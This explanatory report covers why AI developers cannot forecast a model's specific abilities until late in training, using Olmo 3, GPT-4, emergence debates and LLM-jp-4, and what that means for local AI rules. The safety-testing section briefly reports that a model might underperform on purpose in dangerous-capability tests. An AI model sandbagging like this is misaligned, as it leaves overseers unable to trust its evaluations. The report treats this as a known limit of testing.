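# Why AI developers do not know a model's final capabilities until late in training, and what this means for adapting models to local law

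## How a model is trained and when its abilities can be tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the training method, but they do not program in its abilities, so they must test whether it can write working code, summarise a contract or explain how to make a poison. Before training starts, they can forecast the model's average error in predicting text quite well, but they are much worse at forecasting particular abilities. They discover some abilities only shortly before release or after it.

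The European Union, individual US states and other countries set their own rules for AI, so a company that sells one model everywhere must either satisfy all of them or offer different versions. If the company doesn't learn what the model can do until late in training, it may not know until then which rules apply. People disagree about whether this delay is the main obstacle to local versions, or whether cost and the difficulty of sorting users by location matter more.

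Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good example to follow from plan to release because the institute published the data, the code, the intermediate copies of the models and the time each stage took. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading commercial models, so its costs are more useful as proportions than as absolute amounts.

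### Small trial runs

Developers first train many small models to decide how to train the large one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained models with 30 million weights each, every one on a different mixture of web pages, scientific papers and code. They then fitted a formula that predicts how any mixture will score, and picked the mixture with the best predicted score. But models this small do no better than chance on mathematics and programming tests, so those tests can't show which mixture is better.

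Developers get round this by measuring loss, the model's error in predicting text. Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model sees the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. At a probability of 10%, the loss would be 2.3. Lower is better, and developers average the loss over many words. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same idea to test questions by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer and dividing it by the answer's length in bytes. A model that never solves a problem may still give the right solution a higher probability than a rival model does. Developers can use that difference to choose between mixtures, but it doesn't show whether the big model will solve the problem.

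While a developer is still running trials, it can change anything about the model, including the languages it will learn. Each trial uses little computing, but the total is large. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the whole Olmo 3 project used 8.34 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), 82% of them on experiments, failed runs and other development work. Companies also use most of their research and development computing on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final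 runs accounted for 23% and 12% of this spending. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a long run.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo, it took about 47 days. The model trained for nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then for 35 days on 1,024. Two short final phases took a few more days. The training text for one included a lot of mathematics, code and question-answering, and the text for the other included many long documents.

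Throughout training, the developer can track the loss and test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The developer can therefore test abilities well before pretraining ends, but these tests don't show exactly how the finished model will score. One reason is that scores can climb noticeably during learning-rate decay, the planned shrinking of the adjustments to the weights. Olmo's schedule, for example, was set to lower the learning rate from a peak of 0.0006 to a tenth of that.

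Another reason is that developers save some of their most useful data for the end. Ettinger and colleagues compared two data mixtures for the first of Olmo's short final phases, which took about a day and a half in the real run. After a mixture heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, the model scored 60.8 on their mathematics tests and 35.6 on code. After a mixture of general text and question-answering, it scored 27.5 and 11.9, but it did better on non-scientific multiple-choice questions, 78.1 against 69.6. A team that tested its model two days before the end of pretraining could therefore have badly misjudged its final mathematical ability, and could still have changed that ability.

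Replacing most of the training data means starting training again. Morrison and colleagues report that the finished base model of the 32-billion-weight Olmo took 1.12 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Frontier commercial models cost far more. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI also finds that training time for the largest models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, probably near 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

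A company as large as Anthropic could perhaps pay for a second training run more easily than it could spare the months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so when given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all the later training that turns the model into a usable assistant or agent. In Olmo's post-training, the model learned to imitate good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

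These steps took about nine days and went less smoothly than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory is less developed, so they had to run each step several times to find good settings. After the release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the stronger result as Olmo 3.1, whose abilities nobody could have inferred from the earlier model.

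Post-training changes both a model's capabilities and its tendencies, which are easy to confuse. A capability is what the model can do when someone prompts, equips and tests it well, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. A tendency is what it is inclined to do in ordinary use, such as refusing to write that email. At this stage, the developer can measure both on something close to the final product. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Olmo's scores by 8 to 13 points on following instructions and by 5 or 6 points on complex reasoning, so post-training can improve capabilities as well as change tendencies.

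Changing a model also becomes much cheaper once the shared base is trained. The plain assistant version of the 32-billion-weight model needed 7,128 GPU-hours of further training, about 0.6% of what the base had taken, or some $14,000 at about $2 per GPU-hour. The version that reasons at length needed 96,561 GPU-hours, about 9%. These figures cover only the successful runs. More than 91% of the computing for each post-training step went on experiments, so the full cost of a new variant is probably at least ten times higher. For the plain assistant, that is still well below the cost of a new base. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports similar proportions for a much smaller project, in which about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours came after pretraining and the whole run cost roughly €500,000.

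An intermediate option is to pretrain an existing model further on new text, which is the usual way to add languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for adapting Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama to South-East Asian languages. For an Indian model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,000 GPU-hours for the main phase of further pretraining, 17,000 for learning from example answers and only 763 for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude discarded runs.

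### Safety testing, internal use and release

Before release, developers test models for dangerous capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. For hacking, the task might be breaking into a practice server. If the model succeeds, the company holds back the release or deals with the risk first.

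If the model breaks into that server once, testers know it can, but they can conclude much less from a failure. They may have overlooked the relevant danger, or the model may be able to cause the harm in a way their task doesn't test. Their elicitation may also have been poor. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability in a test, for instance by letting it run code and giving it ten attempts instead of one. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might underperform on purpose.

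In one trial for Olmo 3, the team included formatting markers from chat transcripts in the training data, and the model's score on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 49% to zero. The model had started printing the markers in its answers, so the scoring program could no longer read the answers properly. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model could not do arithmetic.

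Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, partly for a logical reason. One working prompt shows that the ability is present, whereas proving it absent would require trying every prompt, tool and bit of extra training that anyone might later apply. Tests that find no sign of an ability can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want development to halt where developers cannot justify the assumptions behind their tests. They concede that testers might justifiably rule out misuse by outsiders if the testers have better access than the outsiders will, such as access to a version without safety training. They see no comparable argument yet for ruling out harm from a model acting on its own.

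A developer who finds a problem at this stage can return to post-training, which takes days or weeks, or add a filter around the model, which does not change the weights. Staff also use the model in their own work, where long tasks and real files can reveal tendencies that do not appear in short tests. This internal use has grown beyond small trials. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

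After release, many more people use the model, for purposes the developer did not plan for. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still retrain, restrict or withdraw it, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. The release date is also a less clear boundary than it used to be. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is probably coming sometime this summer*, OpenAI's chief executive said the sequence was much clearer when the company would train a model, release it and then train a bigger one.

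### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard description of a puzzle in which developers can predict a model's loss more reliably than its specific abilities. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and weights. They can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this curve and use it to estimate the loss of a model they have not yet built. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion.

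The two facts are compatible because adding three-digit numbers is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so that ability can change fast while the average across all predictions hardly moves. Part of the jump may also come from the scoring, since a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. Either way, the company has firm grounds for spending the money but only weak grounds for predicting what the model will be able to do. Altman told the *Financial Times* in 2023, as quoted by Barnett and Thiergart, that until OpenAI trains a model, predicting its capabilities is "like a fun guessing game for us".

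### Absent, untested or found in use

When people say that nobody knew a model could do something, they may be describing any of three situations. In the addition example, the ability did not yet exist. OpenAI would not have found reliable addition in the small versions of GPT-3, however carefully it had tested them.

Sometimes a model has an ability that goes unnoticed because nobody has thought to test for it, even though the test would be easy to run. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring system built for the purpose. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92.

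Some abilities are discovered only in real use. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, recalled that the team noticed during training that the model could speak Italian and write Python, but learned from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) records his account. The right test would have revealed the website ability before release. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, is a better example of discovery through use, because its players found ways to make it discuss any subject. That depended on another company's product and the ingenuity of many players, which a developer can only partly reproduce in testing.

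Each of these situations calls for a different way of complying with a local rule. Suppose a country forbids AI systems to predict whether a person will reoffend. If the ability is present but untested, the developer can turn the rule into a test and run it on checkpoints during pretraining, with months to spare. If the ability does not appear until the last weeks, early tests will not find it, so the developer must either forecast it or set aside time at the end. If it emerges in use, the developer must be able to monitor and change the product after release.

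The amount of work a late discovery causes therefore depends on what the rule covers. If the rule covers what the model does for its users, it concerns a tendency. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for the prohibited predictions, or filter those requests, without knowing how accurate the predictions would have been. For Olmo, a new round of post-training took days. If the rule covers which data went into the model, or requires the ability itself to be removed, the developer may have to repeat pretraining, which for Olmo would take another 47 days and a million GPU-hours.

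## GPT-4: forecasting ability from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published when the model was released in March 2023, has a short section on what is still the best-known attempt to forecast a large model's skill at a particular task before training had finished. The report gives almost no details of how OpenAI built GPT-4 and omits even its size. OpenAI had worked on training methods that behaved the same way in small models and large ones, so that its small trial runs would be a reliable guide to the large model.

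### The two forecasts

The simpler forecast was of loss. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted this scaling law to them:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the final loss, C is the computing power used in training, and the values of a, b and c come from the fit. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used, since no model can guess every next word of a text. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

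Loss on a company's internal code means little to anyone outside, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model has to write a short Python function. If p is the share of attempts that a model gets right on one problem, the formula is:

−average of ln(p) = αC⁻ᵏ

The average is over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI did not publish their values, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose k is 0.1 and the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e⁻², or about 14%. Using 1,000 times more computing power multiplies the left-hand side by 1,000 to the power −0.1, or about one half. That reduces it to about 1, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 37%.

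For HumanEval, the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI used their results to sort the problems into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

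Those six groups leave out the 15 hardest problems. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula only works if every model in the fit solves every problem at least once, given a large number of attempts. OpenAI hypothesized that the same law holds for the hard problems, but it could not estimate their tiny pass rates to check. This seriously limits the method's use as advance warning of a new ability, because it estimates how much more often a large model will do things that small models already do occasionally.

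OpenAI also published no forecast of GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, the result that lawyers probably remember best. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. The company wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

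### A trend that reversed

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected such tasks, and OpenAI used one of them, Hindsight Neglect, as its example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision given the odds. If someone accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win, the right answer is still that they should not have taken it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the solved examples before the question have correct answers but are misleading, because in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. A model could get every example right by looking only at whether the bet won, and then get the real question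 wrong.

Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones were less accurate on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly, and training a few more small models would only have made them more confident in that prediction.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

By the time of GPT-4, researchers had already listed many abilities that seemed to have appeared unexpectedly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level.

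"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" measures scale mainly in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and roughly eight times as much training computation, which showed that more scale could fix the problem without a new design.

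Scale can also change the effect of post-training. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, training on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only models roughly ten times larger. A developer that had tested this method only on its small models would have dropped it. Other researchers soon got a similar method to work in smaller models of a different design, so such thresholds are not fixed.

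Wei and colleagues had already raised scoring as a possible cause of the jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the researcher's choice of score produces most of the jumps. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting any single piece of an answer right rises smoothly. If the answer has n pieces and the grader gives credit only when all of them are right, the probability of scoring the point is roughly pⁿ.

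Take a task with ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Somebody who sees only the final scores will think that the model has suddenly learned to do the task, although each step has merely become somewhat more reliable. (The calculation assumes that mistakes on different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly true, but the curves it gives look much like the published ones.)

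"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its argument on GPT-3 and related models with two arithmetic tasks. Performance improved smoothly with model size when answers were scored by how many parts were wrong, instead of being marked entirely right or wrong. With all-or-nothing scoring but more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

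Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the claimed jumps. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other requires the model's most probable option to be the right one. For LaMDA, another Google model, the jumps under the second rule disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models harshly enough. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in its article on this work that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

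That is a lot to conclude from these experiments, because it is easier to find smooth improvement behind a jump afterwards than to predict when the jump will come. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still flat. This showed them that something was improving, but not at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

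For many purposes the harsh score is the right one. A program that almost runs is no use to a customer, and a ten-step cyberattack that fails at step nine has usually failed as a whole. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the success rate per step, and very precisely for long tasks. With a hundred steps, 98% reliability per step gives a 13% chance of finishing and 99% gives 37%, so an error of one percentage point in the per-step rate can change the forecast nearly threefold.

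### From loss to a multiple-choice score

Scores on multiple-choice tests have been hard to predict, even though the model only has to pick one letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps from the loss to the final score, using five families of models and twelve well-known tests. For every question, it calculates the correlation between the result and training computation across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that the result improves in step with computation, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

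The calculation begins with the loss on the correct answer to one question. On ARC Challenge, a science test used as the main illustration, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at this stage. Converting the loss into a probability does not change the models' ranking, so the rank correlations stay the same.

The next step weakens the correlation. A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, including many that aren't among the answer options. The scorer discards those and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 100%. After this, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the scorer gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise, which weakens the correlation further.

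Rescaling does so much harm because it brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a smaller and a larger model answer the same question with four options, with these invented numbers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 4% | 8% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 2%, 2%, 2% | 12%, 2%, 2% |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 40% | 33% |
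| Point scored | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is better by the measure that scaling laws predict, and it gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model does. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more. To forecast the score, a developer would need to forecast the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain why such accidents need not cancel out, even over thousands of questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either had enough to beat the correct answer, and nothing guarantees an opposite effect on another question. They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as computation increases, presumably because a better model gives more probability to any answer that looks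 plausible. For any given probability of the right answer, though, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

This complicates the 2023 argument, which three of the same researchers had made. They had recommended the Brier score to make abilities appear to improve smoothly, but it barely helped in the newer data because it also depends on the wrong answers. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

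### How often the forecasts hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed data from an earlier study that had related loss to performance on 46 tasks. They found that performance followed a straight line on 18 of the tasks (39%) after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show any trend worth extrapolating.

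Lourie and colleagues also found that choices that sound like technicalities could change the conclusion. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. On one reading-comprehension test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the team measured loss on web text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. They then compared two research groups' results on the same ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's data gave a clean scaling law and the other's went up and down. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options.

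The 39% figure comes from one set of models and a demanding definition of predictability, so it should not be read as an estimate of how often a leading company's forecasts come true. A company can also run far more trials than an academic group can, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the problem. Still, the result undermines the assumption that performance on one task will scale smoothly because performance on others did.

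A model's capabilities also depend partly on chance. Before training, a developer gives the model random weights and shuffles the data, and a number called the random seed determines both the weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of different seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. In one task, the models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between.

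Researchers usually train one model at each size, so their chart depends on which cluster each model happens to fall into. Performance improved gradually with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. Across all seeds, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually.

This finding is evidence against both sides of the dispute. Zhao and colleagues still saw two clusters when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring can't be the whole explanation. But the size at which a single model suddenly succeeds may be well above the minimum at which success is possible, so a model that seems slightly too small to have an ability may lack it only by chance.

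Training a leading language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took a model with half a billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, replaced the weights in its top layers with random numbers, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models couldn't handle the multiple-choice format and scored close to zero. At 10%, one group of models still scored close to zero, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models learned the format. A model three times as large learned it in every run at 10%.

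The larger model's consistency suggests that the random seed matters mainly for abilities just within a model's reach, and that changing it would probably make little difference to most of what a big model does. But the abilities just within reach are also the ones a developer would most like to know about in advance, and a developer normally does only one full-sized training run.

### The best forecasts of 2026

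Forecasting has improved a good deal since GPT-4, and outsiders can now check some of it. The open research project Marin released Delphi, a series of models it built to study scaling. According to the model page for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team published a forecast of the final loss of its largest run in advance, using 300 times less computation than the run itself. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion weights and took 10²³ FLOPs to train.

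Marin forecasts test scores indirectly, because Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance. Like the Olmo team, it looks at the probability that a model gives to the correct answers. It forecasts this probability for the big model, then uses models from other organisations to convert it into a score. The conversion assumes that a given probability means the same score in models with quite different training data. Lourie and colleagues' results are a reason to be a bit nervous about that assumption.

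van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful scores out of the weak models directly, by helping them. If a small model can't solve a maths problem, they show it part of a worked solution, or hide a random share of the solution's words, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. They vary the amount of help in small steps. Accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases, and in the resulting formula more help has much the same effect as a larger model:

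accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training computation (or of the number of weights), and H is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which the formula scales to run from L to A. F is the accuracy of weak models, and accuracy stays at F until the scaled curve rises above it. The researchers fit the formula to small models at many levels of help. To forecast the big model's accuracy, they then put in its C and set H to zero.

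They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the compute used for the largest Delphi model. The largest model scored 25.9%. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Fitting the standard law to models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced its error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 21 points with the standard method and 4.3 with the new one. The standard method's worst forecast was nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

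The number of seeds mattered here too. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a single seed for most of the smaller Delphi sizes, their average error was 10.2 points, and when they averaged over several seeds it was 3.3. A company that wants forecasts this accurate therefore has to train each of its small models several times, which is affordable because small models are cheap to train.

I would not expect a company to match these error figures on a model it has not yet trained. The large models already existed, and the researchers chose the shape of their formula after looking at results from whole families, including the large models. Delphi is also weak by commercial standards. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same maths test in 2023, though OpenAI had included some of the test's practice problems in GPT-4's training data.

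*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, fits a power law to the logarithm of accuracy without using loss, much as OpenAI did for HumanEval. This method works when the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed, and van Adrichem and colleagues point out that it relies on models that already score above chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts accuracy. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a conventional curve, but it uses the model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, so it helps most once training is under way.

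### What the optimists can and cannot forecast

The case for optimism about forecasting is fairly strong. Developers can forecast loss to within a fraction of a percent. Many of the jumps in ability that alarmed people in 2022 were partly caused by how tests were scored, and even a model that scores zero provides some information when given hints. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that combining dozens of tests gives clearer trends than any single test, and aggregates such as Anthropic's capability index rely on the same effect. A company that wants to know roughly how much better its next model will be at maths or coding can probably find out before it commits the money. That may be enough for it to decide which safeguards to start building.

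Laws, however, tend to concern single abilities, which can improve suddenly while the average hardly changes, as GPT-3's ability to add numbers did. A rule about AI that helps people make weapons applies to one such ability, and developers can't tell from a forecast of general ability whether the next model will have it.

Researchers have studied difficult tasks much less than easy ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier work on scaling laws had not covered hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. It also cites a finding that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently. Hints extend the range, but they require a correct worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to write as models improve. They have not tried the method on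 safety tests or on long tasks where a model acts as an agent. They estimate that a single attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so even measuring the ability accurately is expensive.

A forecast of the pretrained model also omits whatever post-training adds. This mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. But reinforcement learning on the largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin had predicted so closely, raised its success rate on hard competition problems during training from about 4% to 29%, according to the page for *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*. Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to reinforcement learning as well. The hinted forecasts did cover some post-trained models, but those models' small relatives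 had already been post-trained. To copy this, a developer would have to settle its post-training method early and apply it to the small models first, but developers often keep changing the method until shortly before release.

None of these forecasts covers a tendency, such as how often a model will refuse requests or flatter users. They are also of little use for local languages. OpenAI tested the finished GPT-4 in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, among others, but its published forecasts covered only code, and Marin trained Delphi mostly on English web pages. An official in Riga who wants to know how well next year's model will answer questions about Latvian law would have to wait and test it.

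## LLM-jp-4 and Nemotron 3 Super: rising scores at the end of pretraining

Instead of forecasting a big model's scores from smaller models, developers can test the big model's checkpoints while it trains. But a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining usually scores lower than the finished model, because the developer hasn't yet lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, or added the data it is keeping for the end. The Japanese project LLM-jp and the chipmaker Nvidia both published unusually detailed accounts of this in 2026.

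### Trial endings in LLM-jp-4

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that LLM-jp built from scratch with a focus on Japanese. The team pretrained each on about 10.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It ran its trial endings on the smaller model, which has 8.6 billion weights.

After a brief warm-up, the team kept the learning rate constant for most of the run. To find out how good the model would be if they stopped early, they copied it, trained the copy for another 100,000 steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, and tested the result. They continued training the original at the full rate.

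The team made three such copies, which finished at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each time, scores rose rapidly once the learning rate began to fall. The third copy became the official result of the first phase of pretraining. Each decay used about 210 billion tokens, so the first two together used the equivalent of 4% of pretraining.

The team then changed the training data and trained at a constant rate for almost 4 trillion more tokens, while scores improved gradually. When the final decay began, after about 10 trillion tokens, scores increased sharply. Two of the tests that gained most were GSM8K, the school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks on which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Both require several correct steps in a row, which magnifies small improvements. (The training text included problems from GSM8K itself in both phases,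 which makes that score weaker evidence of mathematical ability in general.)

The final decay took up only the last 4% of pretraining, so someone who tested the model when pretraining was 95% complete would still have underestimated its final capabilities.

### Why smaller updates help

Each update to a model is based on a small sample of text, so it is partly improvement and partly noise. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares training to travelling down a river valley, where the height of the ground is the loss and the river slopes gently downhill along the valley floor. Large updates move the model downstream quickly but also bounce it between the hillsides, so it is probably some way above the river. Switching to smaller updates later lets it settle near the river. Small updates would be a poor choice from the start, because the model would stay close to the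 river but move downstream very slowly.

On this account, most of the progress that appears during the decay happened earlier, and the bouncing hid it.

LLM-jp lowered the learning rate according to this formula:

learning rate = peak × (1 − √p)

Here p is the share of the decay that the model has completed. The smaller model's learning rate peaked at 0.0003, and its final decay lasted 50,000 steps. After 500 steps, p is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the learning rate is 90% of the peak, or 0.00027. After 12,500 steps, p is 0.25 and the rate is half the peak, or 0.00015. After 40,500 steps, p is 0.81 and the rate is 0.00003. The rate falls fastest at the beginning, so it is below half the peak for the last three quarters of the decay.

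Nvidia used the same curve. *WSM* (2025), a paper about replacing decay with averaging, compared several curves on the same model and data, and Nvidia's gave the best scores.

### Smaller updates or better data?

Many developers switch to better data at about the time they start the decay, so it is hard to tell which change raised the scores. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, attributes the sharp fall in loss during its decay to the extra high-quality text. If the loss also falls when the data stay the same, the extra text can explain only part of that fall.

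In LLM-jp-4, the two changes came almost 4 trillion tokens apart, so new data can't explain the jump at 10 trillion. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate more directly in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained many small models on the same data from start to finish and lowered the learning rate over the last 20% of the tokens. The loss fell more for models with high learning rates and for models that used less text per update. Both conditions make updates noisier, so the result fits the river valley account.

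Researchers disagree about whether developers can predict the improvement from decay well enough to skip measuring it. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that decay lowered the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%, and concluded that developers could leave it out of their trials and correct for it later. But that work used diffusion models, which don't write one token after another as most language models do. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the improvement varied with model size, the amount of data and the training settings. Developers of ordinary language models would therefore do better to measure the improvement than to assume a fixed value.

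The effect on abilities varies even more than the effect on loss. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) compared a constant learning rate with a falling one on the same data. Lowering the learning rate improved general knowledge and code but hardly changed science reasoning.

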